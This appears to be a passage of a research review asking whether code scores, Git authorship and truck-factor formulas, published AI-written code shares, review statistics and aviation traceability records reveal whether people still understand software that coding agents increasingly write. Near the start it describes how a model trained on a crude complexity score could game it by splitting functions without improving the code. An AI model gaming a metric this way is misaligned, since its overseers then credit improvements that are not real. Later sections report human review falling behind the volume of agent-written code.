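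Developers can also train a model to score well on such measures. *Beyond Pass@k* describes a score that combines readability, consistency with the developer's style and ease of review, using a set of tasks that 120 developers helped to annotate. Training a model on this score raised the model's result by 16 points, while the share of tasks it solved at the first attempt fell by only one percentage point. People also reviewed code optimised for the score 28% faster, and the share of defects they found rose by 15 percentage points. These review results matter more than the higher score, which on its own could show only that the model had learned to produce what the score rewards.

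Training on a cruder score could easily go wrong. A model could split `charge_customers` into three functions, one with the loop and one for each `if`. Each would have a cyclomatic complexity of 2 and a cognitive complexity of 1, so the total cognitive complexity would fall from 6 to 3. But the service would do the same thing, and a reader would have to follow three functions to see when it charges a customer.

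### Choosing what to test

Scores computed from the code's text are most useful for deciding where to use better tests of understanding. If the billing firm can test its engineers on only ten functions this month, it could choose several of the longest or most deeply nested, since people will probably need more time to understand those. Line count is a sensible first measure. SonarSource's tool flags functions with a cognitive complexity above 15 by default, but Muñoz Barón and colleagues found too little data on such complex code to recommend any threshold.

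A score can also help identify reviews that were too quick. An engineer who approves 300 lines of nested code after 20 seconds almost certainly hasn't understood it, although spending an hour on it wouldn't prove that they had.

The firm should choose some of the functions at random and others by how much harm a mistake in them would do. `charge_customers` has a cognitive complexity of 6, far below the tool's threshold, so a firm that tested people only on complicated code might never ask them why the ledger entry comes first.

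## Do records of who wrote the code show who understands it?

Records of who wrote the code might show who has read it, which scores calculated from the code alone can't do. Version-control systems such as Git store each change, called a commit, under the name of the person who submitted it. Researchers have long used these records to estimate who knows which parts of a system. The estimates take little work because the records already exist, but they assume that people understand the code they submit. That assumption is much less safe when people use coding agents.

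### Calculating a truck factor

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, published an algorithm that uses Git records to estimate a project's truck factor, the number of departures that would leave it short of knowledgeable people:

1. List the project's source files, leaving out documentation and code that comes from other projects.
2. Merge the accounts of anyone who appears under several names or email addresses.
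3. Trace the history of each file, including any changes of name.
4. Score each developer's authorship of each file, and use the scores to name the file's authors.
5. Remove the developer who is an author of the most files. Repeat until fewer than half of the files have an author left. The truck factor is the number of people removed.

The score in step 4 is the degree of authorship (DOA), which earlier researchers had developed on other systems:

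DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 FA + 0.164 DL − 0.321 ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 for the person who created the file and 0 for everyone else. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and AC is the number other people have made. Creating a file raises the score about as much as seven later changes. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score anyone has for it.

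Suppose Ana created the billing firm's ledger file, and the three engineers have made 13 changes to it:

| Engineer | Created the file | Own changes | Others' changes | DOA | Share of top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 4 | 9 | 4.31 | 100% |
| Ben | No | 8 | 5 | 4.03 | 94% |
| Chloe | No | 1 | 12 | 2.63 | 61% |

Ana and Ben are authors of the ledger, and Chloe isn't. If the service has ten files, Ana might be the only author of four, Ben of two and Chloe of two, with Ana and Ben both authors of the other two. The algorithm removes Ana first, because she is an author of six files. Six of the ten files still have an author, so it removes Ben next. Only Chloe's two files then have an author, so the truck factor is 2.

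### What developers thought of the estimates

Avelino and colleagues ran the algorithm on 133 popular projects hosted on GitHub. About a third had a truck factor of 1, and 65% had a truck factor of 2 or less. Linux had the highest, at 57. The results depended heavily on which files the researchers counted. Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, scored 250 with its thousands of short installation recipes and 2 without them.

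To check the estimates, the researchers posted questions on the public pages of 114 projects and got usable replies from 62. Developers on 84% of the projects that gave a clear answer agreed, at least partly, that the algorithm had picked the main developers. Only 53% agreed, at least partly, that the project would be in trouble without those people. Most of those who disagreed said that somebody else could take over. Two projects had already lost the people the algorithm picked and had carried on, although one left some problems unresolved for a long time before a new maintainer stepped in.

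The survey therefore supports using the algorithm to find a project's main developers, but gives less support for using it to predict what happens when they leave. The survey also didn't test what anyone knew about the code. Several developers objected that the algorithm had picked people who were no longer active. The DOA formula has no term for time, so someone who created a file ten years ago keeps the credit unless others change it heavily. One developer said that even the original author of old code has to approach it "with essentially fresh eyes".

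### Adding time and file size

A later formula, the degree of expertise (DOE), takes account of how long ago a person last changed the file. Cury and Avelino (2024), in *Knowledge Islands*, use it in a tool that calculates a truck factor for every folder of a project:

DOE = 5.28223 + 0.23173 ln(1 + Adds) + 0.36151 FA − 0.19421 ln(1 + NumDays) − 0.28761 ln(Size)

Adds is the number of lines the developer has added to the file, NumDays is the number of days since their last commit to it, and Size is the file's length in lines. FA again shows who created the file. The researchers report that DOE identified experts better than earlier models and made truck factor estimates more accurate.

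Suppose Ana creates a 200-line file today and writes every line. Her score is:

5.28223 + 0.23173 ln(201) + 0.36151 − 0.19421 ln(1) − 0.28761 ln(200) = 5.35

If an AI wrote 160 of the lines and the firm credits Ana with only the other 40, the first logarithm becomes ln(41). The table compares this with two other cases.

| Ana's work on the 200-line file | DOE |
|---|---|
| Wrote every line today | 5.35 |
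| Submitted it today, with 160 lines credited to AI | 4.98 |
| Wrote every line a year ago and hasn't changed it since | 4.20 |
| Submitted it today, with all 200 lines credited to AI | 4.12 |

Crediting four-fifths of the file to AI lowers Ana's score by only 7%, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of lines. Even if she wrote none of the file, her score would be about the same as if she had written all of it a year ago. Without a correction for AI, she would get the full 5.35 for a file she accepted from an agent and never opened.

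### Ownership and defects

If authorship records reflect knowledge, code should have more faults when most of its contributors made only a few changes. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues tested this on Windows Vista and Windows 7 in *Don’t Touch My Code!* (2011). They measured ownership as the share of a component's changes made by its top contributor, and counted minor contributors, who had each made less than 5% of the changes. Both measures were related to faults found before release and failures afterwards. According to *U Owns the Code That Changes* (2023), the number of minor contributors was strongly correlated with defects even after the researchers allowed for the component's size, its complexity and how much it had changed.

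In *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015) found a similar relationship in four Microsoft products. They used ownership measures to predict which files would have at least one bug fix. About 74% of the files their model flagged did have one, but it flagged only 38% of all the files with bug fixes.

The evidence from open-source software is weaker. *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Falleri and Blanc) examined seven Java systems and found a clear correlation between ownership and faults in fewer than half of them at best. The correlation disappeared after adjustment for module size. *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foucault, Teyton and colleagues, 2015) examined seven projects in several languages, using bug fixes identified by hand for more reliable data. It confirmed a relationship, but ownership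 was less important than the number of lines, changes or developers. Results from companies are also mixed. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (2024) found only a weak correlation between minor contributors and bugs in nine projects at one company, although strong ownership was associated with better code there.

Some studies count commits while others count lines (*Code Ownership*, 2024), and this difference may explain some of the disagreement. Rahman and Devanbu looked at individual lines and found that faulty code tended to be the work of a single developer, roughly the opposite of what the Windows results suggest.

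Even the strongest of these correlations provides little evidence about understanding, because the researchers counted defects and inferred expertise from the number of changes. Greiler and colleagues mention another explanation, that code without a main contributor may have nobody who takes responsibility for testing and maintaining it. In that case, a component could have many faults even if all its contributors understood it well.

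Repair times are closer to a test of understanding. *Governing the Commons* (2024) summarises an analysis by Borg and colleagues of 40 private repositories (collections of a project's code and history). In low-quality code, people who had contributed little to a file needed 45% more time than its main contributors for small changes and 93% more for large ones. Unfamiliarity with the code is a plausible reason, though the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

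### Subtracting the AI's lines

One way to adapt authorship records to AI is to stop crediting people with lines an AI wrote. Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, simulated this on 24 popular projects. To choose a realistic amount of credit to remove, they searched GitHub for source files containing links to shared ChatGPT conversations and compared the code in each conversation with the lines the developer had added. On average, 39% of the code matched exactly.

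They then assumed that AI had helped with 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of each developer's files, and removed 39% of the lines the developer had added to those files. This gave 120 truck factors, five for each project. Of these, 86 were lower than the project's original value, typically by two people, one was higher, and the other 33 were unchanged. For example, the truck factor of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, fell from 18 to 16 when they assumed AI had helped with half of each developer's files.

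Cury and Avelino assumed that developers learn less from copied code and did not test any developers, so the simulation shows how the formula responds to the discount but not how much less people understand. The 39% comes mostly from very small projects, at a time when people pasted code from a chat window.

The choice of formula can change the truck factor far more than the discount for AI does. Rails, a popular tool for building websites, had a truck factor of 9 in Avelino and colleagues' 2016 paper and 455 in the 2025 one, before any discount for AI. Linux went from 57 to 604. Both projects had changed in the meantime, and the earlier figure for Linux left out hardware driver code. But Rails is unlikely to have become fifty times less dependent on its main developers, so a company shouldn't treat the number as a literal count of the people it could safely lose.

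A company may also not know which lines to subtract. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that OpenAI's coding agent Codex did not sign its commits. The commits appeared under the developer's own account, and fewer than 2% carried any sign of the agent. If a developer submits a new file that Codex wrote and nobody else changes it, the DOA formula gives the developer at least 4.39 for creating it, which is enough to count as an author.

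### Can better weights save the record?

Wheeler argues that corrections like this one can't work. In his view, the truck factor, both kinds of expertise score and estimates of the knowledge lost when people leave all depend on inferring that someone who wrote a piece of code understands it. A person who merges an agent's code, adding it to the project, may have studied it, skimmed it or not looked at it at all, and the record of authorship is the same in each case. He concludes that all of these measures fail for the same reason.

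Wheeler rejects the idea of giving more weight to changes that people reviewed carefully, or less to those they merged within seconds. He argues that any record is now compatible with full, partial or no understanding, so weighting can't recover the missing information. Someone may also understand a file thoroughly from reading it, without ever changing it. He would still use the truck factor for code that people wrote themselves.

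The argument wrongly infers "uncorrelated with understanding" from "compatible with any level of understanding". Suppose the billing firm picks 100 files that its agent wrote and tests two people on each, the engineer who merged it and a randomly chosen colleague. The engineers who merged the files pass on 50 of them, and the colleagues pass on 30. The record is compatible with both passing and failing, but when a file breaks, the firm would still do better to call the engineer who merged it. If those engineers had passed on only 31, the record would be nearly worthless. Logic alone can't establish how much the record is worth, so it has to be measured.

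Existing evidence suggests that authorship still correlates somewhat with understanding when people write code with AI. Participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment found more faults in code they had produced with a chat assistant than in code they had never seen. The correlation is probably weaker with agents, since users in Balepur and colleagues' experiment could barely recognise their own code. That experiment also gives a reason to doubt Wheeler's claim about weights, because students who approved the agent's edits one file at a time understood their code better than those who didn't. A log of how people review changes therefore contains information that a list of authors lacks, even if careful review was partly a sign of ability.

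Wheeler's argument is stronger when applied to the truck factor as people use it today, because the algorithm treats every author as an expert. If each engineer who merges an agent-written file has only a 50% chance of understanding it, and those chances are independent, there is a 25% chance that neither author of a two-author file understands it. The algorithm would count that file as safe even after one author had left. If engineers start reading less of what they merge, that chance will rise while the truck factor stays the same. A high truck factor is therefore much less reassuring than it used to be, though a low one is still a reason to check who knows the code.

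### A test of the argument

To test his argument, Wheeler proposes that researchers collect many systems built largely by AI, calculate each one's truck factor, and measure how well its team understands it. They would then see what happens when something breaks in a new way. He predicts that teams with a healthy truck factor but poor understanding will take longer to fix the problem, escalate it more often, and fail more often on the first attempt. If the truck factor predicts these outcomes as well as it did before AI, he accepts that his argument is wrong.

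Wheeler adds that nobody can run this experiment yet, because no instrument measures understanding across a whole system and team. That seems too pessimistic, since a one-off study doesn't need the continuous, unobtrusive measure he has in mind. Checking the condition that would refute him requires only truck factors and incident records from before and after a company adopted agents. For the rest of the experiment, researchers could study components instead of whole systems. A company could test two engineers on each of 40 components, as it would to calculate tested coverage, and compare the results with the authorship records. Over the next year, it could see whether the test results or the authorship records better predict how long repairs take.

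The harder problem is that agents may fix most failures before anyone has to understand them. Neither measure would then predict repair times well, and we would learn little from the result about what people know. The study would have to focus on failures that people had to diagnose themselves.

### Who repairs what agents write

Agents already make many of these repairs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 6,774 pull requests (proposed changes) that five coding agents wrote and popular open-source projects merged, most of them in the first seven months of 2025. They looked for later changes that fixed a fault in the original within 30 days. An AI model judged most of the possible fixes, and a human check found that about 90% of those it accepted were real fixes.

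About 4.5% of the agents' changes needed such a fix. Their odds of needing one were 1.62 times those of changes people made in the same projects over the same period (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the pull requests that fixed agents' code, while people opened 27.4% and other agents opened the rest. People opened 89.1% of the fixes to people's changes.

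Programmers used to learn something about how their code fails by repairing it. As Takerngsaksiri and colleagues note, experienced insiders in human teams adopt code that others have abandoned, but when an agent writes a change and then repairs it, there is no such insider. However, the record would look the same even if a person had found the fault, worked out its cause and told the agent what to do. The researchers also cite a study of 508 agent-generated files in which people made 83.2% of the commits, so people seem to return to agents' files for other work.

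The same study compared agents' pull requests within each project and found that one with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Authorship formulas treat each extra change as a sign of knowledge, but many changes may also mean that the work was going badly.

Authorship records may also come to understate what experts know. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu and Poonacha K., 2025) found that after GitHub Copilot arrived, core developers of open-source projects reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. DOA and DOE don't count reviewing, so these developers could seem to be losing expertise even if reviewing kept their knowledge up to date.

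### Feeling that the code is one's own

Researchers also use "ownership" to mean the feeling that code is one's own, which they measure with questionnaires. This feeling differs from a person's share of the changes and from the ability to answer questions about the code.

AI weakens the feeling that code is one's own. In the experiment in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT considered 44.6% of their submitted code their own on average, compared with 80.8% for students who could use Google but not AI. Half of the students without AI said they were the sole author of their code, but only two of the 29 with ChatGPT did.

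In *Whose Code Is It?*, Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026) had each participant program with three levels of AI help. Participants' sense of possessing the code fell with each increase in the AI's contribution. Their sense of identity with the code stayed about the same until the AI wrote all of it, and then dropped substantially.

People who feel that they own code may also understand it better. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), developers who discussed the value of feeling ownership of their code said that knowing it deeply helps them fix problems faster. That is their impression, and neither experiment shows that the people who felt the least ownership understood the least. A programmer can be proud of a file they wrote years ago but have forgotten how it works. They can also understand a file an agent wrote without feeling that it is theirs.

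Seo and colleagues found that participants' sense of responsibility was more stable than their feeling of possession. It fell when the AI did more, but didn't disappear, and participants remained equally willing to accept accountability for code in production. The billing firm may therefore still be able to use the name on a commit to identify who will take responsibility for a double charge, even when that engineer can't explain how it happened.

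## What does the share of AI-written code say about human understanding?

The figure that AI companies publish most often about their code is the AI-written share, the fraction of new or accepted code that AI generated under some counting rule. It doesn't measure anything about people, so even a share of 90% is only weak evidence that hardly anyone at the company can still understand its systems.

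### What the companies report

Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) takes its figure from a securities filing in which Anthropic counted code contributions. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) traces a widely repeated 80% figure to a June report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. The May figure covers less code. According to Tokenfeed's *Claude now writes 90 of Anthropics code*, the company's leaders already put the share above 90% if they included scripts and experimental work. Comparing the May and September figures therefore doesn't show how much of the rise is real.

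Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that the share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, and that human developers review the generated code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites Google's figure alongside a Sonar survey, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The gap between 42% and 75% means little because the survey covered different people and an earlier period, and used a looser definition.

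Fraga (2026) reports in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* that by October 2026 Pichai no longer considered the percentage of AI-written code relevant at Google. The company now tracks productivity and quality instead, which don't measure human understanding either.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This is a better indication of human understanding than a count of lines of code, because whoever leads a piece of work decides what to try. It also suggests that Claude wasn't leading most of the research even when it wrote nearly all the code. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a person can supervise research without understanding it well. Google's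 safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) likewise finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research while people remain involved.

### One week, three shares

Suppose the billing firm merges ten changes in a week, totaling 1,000 lines. Ana has an agent write two large changes. Ben writes four in an editor that suggests code as he types, and half of his lines are suggestions he accepted. Chloe writes four by hand. To keep the arithmetic simple, every line has 40 characters.

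| Engineer | Changes | Lines merged | Lines from AI | Characters typed | Characters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 700 | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 4 | 200 | 100 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Chloe | 4 | 100 | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |

One rule divides the characters people accepted from the editor's suggestions by all the characters they typed or accepted. This gives 4,000 / 12,000, or 33%, but leaves out the code from Ana's agent, which writes directly to the files. Counting merged lines gives 800 / 1,000, or 80%. Counting changes labeled "AI-written" gives 2 / 10, or 20%, if the firm labels only the agent's work, and 60% if it also labels Ben's changes. If 600 of Ana's lines are test data and the firm excludes them, the share of lines drops from 80% to 50%.

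The three engineers understand exactly as much whichever figure the firm publishes.

Outsiders have to estimate the share of AI-written code from traces that AI tools leave in public records. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found such traces in 17% of the pull requests it examined by the end of its study period. The true share was probably higher, since some agents, such as Codex, don't mark their work as AI-written.

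### More code for each reader

A high share is still worrying because most experiments found a loss of understanding, and because it usually comes with more code for each person to read. In the October filing, Anthropic put the code contributed per engineer per day at more than 45 times its 2024 level, when people wrote nearly all of it by hand. If an engineer still writes as much by hand as in 2024, handwritten code is about 1/45 of the new total, and Claude's share is about 98%.

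"Over 90%" could mean just over 90% or 98%. There are nine AI-written lines for every handwritten one at 90%, and 49 at 98%. The share can barely rise further, but the amount of code that people would have to read can keep growing.

The figure of 45 may partly reflect how it was counted, since Tokenfeed reports an eightfold increase for the second quarter of 2026 and output is unlikely to have grown more than fivefold in the next quarter. Even so, The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* reports that people at Anthropic were struggling to keep up by June, when human code review had become the new bottleneck.

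The best data on what happens to code review come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the share the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

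The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Automated reviewers took up much of the difference:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approval by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

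Given the growth in volume, these percentages imply that the number of pull requests no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, while the number on which a reviewer wrote something rose by about two-thirds. So people at this company examined more code than before, but fell far behind the growth in volume.

Open-source projects show a more extreme version of this. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Developers who had contributed little to a project got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than its core members did. We would expect these developers to know the code least. They may have studied their changes carefully, but nobody else checked the ones merged without review.

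### Judging code without typing it

People can also understand code they didn't type by specifying what it must do, reading it line by line, and testing it against cases the AI agent didn't cover. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an agent that worked unattended for 11 hours to speed up a Google software framework with nearly 800 source files. Engineers then reviewed its proposals, shipped two optimisations and rejected four.

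AI wrote every line of that code, but somebody had to understand the framework well enough to reject four proposals from a capable model. Google published the case to promote that model, so it probably isn't typical. It still shows a limitation of the AI-written share, which counts only code that people accept. A team can report 100% whether it rejects two-thirds of its agent's work or accepts everything.

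The extra code may also matter less than its volume suggests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic didn't yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, although its engineers were producing many times more code than in 2024. Some of that code is presumably throwaway scripts, which add nothing to cognitive debt.

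The label on a change is also a poor guide to whether anyone reviewed it. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get a human review, and drew about 9% more comments. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, AI-written pull requests were reviewed less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed them. "Fleet operators", people who direct many agents at once, had the lowest review rate, at under 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before they had agents, so some of them were already working with little review. How a person works seems to matter more for review than whether AI wrote the change.

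### A steady revert rate

Despite the thinner review, He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes. Engineers were also no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features over the next two weeks. This could mean that the engineers still understood what they were merging.

He et al. conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. Reverts per developer increased, but more slowly than pull requests, which kept down the share of pull requests that were reverted. The measure also misses faults that take months to appear.

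The revert rate is an even weaker measure of understanding, because people revert a change only after somebody notices a problem. Suppose an agent moves the billing service's ledger entries into one batch at the end of the night, and nobody objects. The change passes its tests, but when the service crashes six months later, some customers are charged twice. Until then, the revert rate doesn't reveal that nobody understood the change. An engineer who understood the ledger would have reverted it on the first day, which would have raised the rate. A more reliable agent would lower the rate even at a firm where nobody read any of the code.

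### Pairing the share with a test

The AI-written share would be more informative if the billing firm also reported what share of AI-written changes a named person can explain on request, how long people spend reviewing each change, and how important the code is.

The firm would name one engineer responsible for each change when merging it, so that it can't pick the best-informed colleague later. Each month it would draw 20 AI-written changes at random, ten from code where a mistake could cost customers money and ten from the rest. The responsible engineer would explain the change and predict what would happen if one detail were different, with the code open but without notice or AI help.

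Suppose two teams get these results:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written share of merged lines | 90% | 90% |
| Critical changes explained | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Other changes explained | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median reading time, critical changes | 25 minutes | 3 minutes |

The two teams have the same share of AI-written code, and each explained 14 of its 20 changes. But team B knows its help pages thoroughly and its ledger badly, a difference that shows only when the changes are split by importance. Ten changes are too few to be sure, so the firm should test team B on more of the ledger before it concludes much.

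The reading times make luck a less likely explanation if they actually measure time spent reading. He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, but that interval includes waiting time, which increased as the queue grew. Tools that record how long a change is open on screen also count time when the reviewer is away, so only the very short times are informative.

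### Choosing where to test

Even on its own, the AI-written share can help a firm decide where to test people first. The firm needs a separate figure for each component, because a company-wide average hides the differences between them. At one company, He et al. found that adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

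A sudden rise in the share of AI-written code is a better reason to test people's understanding than a high share. If the AI-written share of changes to the ledger rises from 20% in March to 90% in June, under the same counting rule, the way people learn about the ledger has changed since the March test, and the firm should repeat the test. A high share matters less where people have worked with agents for a year and keep passing the tests.

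A low share of AI-written code is no reason to skip a component when measuring human understanding. The published figures cover new code, and most of a system may be old. The codebase in He and colleagues' study grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines in two years, so even if AI had written all of the new lines, it would have written only 38% of the total. The company's oldest code dates from 2012, and some of the people who wrote it have probably left. People also seem to be reading one another's code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half from early 2024, and that comments on pull requests with no trace of AI fell to the same level as those on AI-written ones.

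## Do the traceability records of safety-critical software show understanding?

To get flight software approved, a company must record why each part exists, not only who or what wrote it. These traceability records link each requirement to the design, code and tests that implement it, and link those back to the requirement. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices already keep such records, but the records may not show that anyone understands the software.

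The strictest well-known rules are in DO-178C, a guidance document that the standards bodies RTCA (American) and EUROCAE (European) completed in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as a way to get aircraft software approved. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* tells companies following DO-178C to satisfy every objective for their software's level and to produce data showing that they have.

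### Levels and objectives

A separate safety assessment gives each piece of software a level, based on the worst thing that could happen if it misbehaves.

| Level | Worst effect | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |

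Level E, for software that can't affect safety, has no objectives. *Structural coverage* is the share of the code's structure that the tests exercise.

Two NASA researchers, Holloway and Graydon (2018), reconstructed the argument behind these lists in *Explicate '78*. At level D, a company writes high-level requirements, links them to the requirements for the aircraft system, and tests the finished program against them. At level C, it also writes low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from, and links them to the code. At level B, someone other than the author must do many of the checks. Level A adds only two objectives but requires more independent checking.

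### One requirement, from the aircraft to the test

Suppose a company is writing a warning for pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. A simplified chain might look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Warn the crew in time to lower the wheels |
| High-level requirement | Sound a warning below 500 feet if the wheels aren't locked down |
| Low-level requirement | Call `sound_warning` if `height` is under 500 and `locked` is false |
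| Code | The two lines below |
| Tests | Tests 1 to 3 below |

```c
if (height < 500 && !locked)
    sound_warning();
```

| Test | Height in feet | Wheels locked? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | No | Warning |
| 2 | 400 | Yes | Silence |
| 3 | 600 | No | Silence |

An engineer can read the chain downwards to check that every requirement has code and a test, and upwards to check that every line of code serves a requirement.

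Test 1 runs both lines, so it is enough for statement coverage at level C. Level B also needs test 2, so that the decision comes out both true and false. Level A needs all three tests, because they must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the wheels, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in the height. A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests to show this, so ten conditions need at least 11, compared with 1,024 to try every combination.

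Full coverage doesn't prove the code is right. If the programmer had typed `<=` instead of `<`, all three tests would still pass. Only a test at exactly 500 feet would expose the mistake.

### Code without a requirement

Now suppose a coding agent adds a line at the top of the function, `if (ground_test) return;`, so that mechanics can work without setting off the alarm. Nobody asked for this line. The company bases its tests on the requirements, so no test makes the function return early, and the coverage report shows a gap.

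DO-178C lists four explanations for such a gap. The tests may be incomplete, in which case the company adds a test. A requirement may be missing, so the company writes it. The code may have no purpose, in which case the company normally has to remove it. Or the code may be meant for another configuration of the aircraft, and the company must show that it can't run by accident. At level A, the company also has to check any machine instructions the compiler added that don't correspond to a line of source code.

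Someone has to find out why the line is there before choosing among these explanations. Naur thought that a programmer who has the theory of a program can justify each part of it, and DO-178C comes closest to requiring that here. It is easier, though, to close the gap by writing a requirement that matches the line. DO-178C limits this shortcut by making the company send any requirement that doesn't follow from a higher one to the people who assess the whole system's safety. In this example, they might ask what happens if `ground_test` is still on at take-off.

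### Cars and medical devices

ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, and IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, also call for links between requirements and tests. Their levels are lettered in the opposite order from DO-178C's, with D the strictest for cars and C for medical devices. ISO 26262 recommends coverage measures much like those in DO-178C, with stricter ones for more dangerous functions. IEC 62304 sets no coverage measure but calls for companies to link each step they take to control a risk with the software and its tests.

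The links can be coarse or fine. A link may only connect one whole document to another, which is little help to someone who wants to know about one line. Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for car software, requires a separate link for each safety-relevant requirement, according to its *Traceability concept*.

### Do the links help people change code?

In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015), Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed tested whether traceability is useful to developers. They gave 71 people real maintenance tasks from two projects the participants had not written, the scheduling tool GanttProject and the healthcare system iTrust. Each person did half the tasks with trace links and half without. Participants sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend on whether they could solve the problem, not how well they could program.

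With the links, people worked 24% faster and produced 50% more correct solutions on average, which implies nearly twice as many correct solutions per hour.

These gains are large, and the task is relevant to understanding because the participants had to work out how to change code they hadn't written, much as an engineer who inherits an agent's code must. But the participants could consult the links as they worked, and the links may mainly have saved them from searching. To find out whether the participants had learned how the program works, Mäder and Egyed would have had to test them again without the links. The experiment also tested how links help people who use them, whereas a company can keep a complete set that nobody opens between approvals.

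### Why machine learning breaks the chain

When an agent writes ordinary code, engineers can still link each line to a requirement, as they can with any other code. But an aircraft's neural network for finding the runway in camera images might have ten million weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody could name the requirement that a particular weight serves. Each weight contributes a little to many answers, and changing most weights alone would have no meaningful effect.

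Structural coverage also fails. The code that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds, in the same order for every image, so a test with a single photograph can run nearly every statement and produce an almost perfect coverage report.

Aviation bodies recognise the problem. In *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), the engineering standards body SAE International analyses why companies can't reliably apply existing standards to AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told Asian and Pacific authorities in September 2026 that breaking requirements down step by step may not fully describe how a learned system behaves, and that the model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and the learning process.

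EASA's response is *learning assurance*, which moves much of the proof from code to data and training. As Aviation Today (2021) reported, the agency wanted evidence that the data are correct, complete and representative. It saw the main difficulty as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples will perform well on data outside those samples.

Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021), written with a company that develops machine learning for aircraft, describes a W instead:

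1. Set the requirements for the learned component.
2. Collect and prepare the data.
3. Plan the training, train the model and verify the result.
4. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, and verify it again there.
5. Check the data and the learning independently, then test against the original requirements.

The runway finder might be required to recognise a runway from three kilometres in rain. The company would link this requirement to a description of the images it needs, then to the images it collected, and then to the model's results on rainy images held out of training. If only 40 of 50,000 images show rain at night, the records will reveal the shortage.

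This chain explains why the data was included, but not why the network gives the answers it does. If every runway in the collection has fresh white markings, the network may have learned to rely on white stripes. Every link in the chain could be correct, and the engineers might still wrongly predict that the network will recognise a runway under snow. Forward and counterfactual simulation would test their ability to predict the network's behaviour better than the records would.

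Even the links to the data are hard to make. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about the aircraft's operation into requirements for the network, or on keeping the two linked.

### Rules still being written

EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025. They cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not responded to the comments, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA has also been extending its technical guidance. In June 2026 it released a draft that covers more kinds of AI, as well as systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

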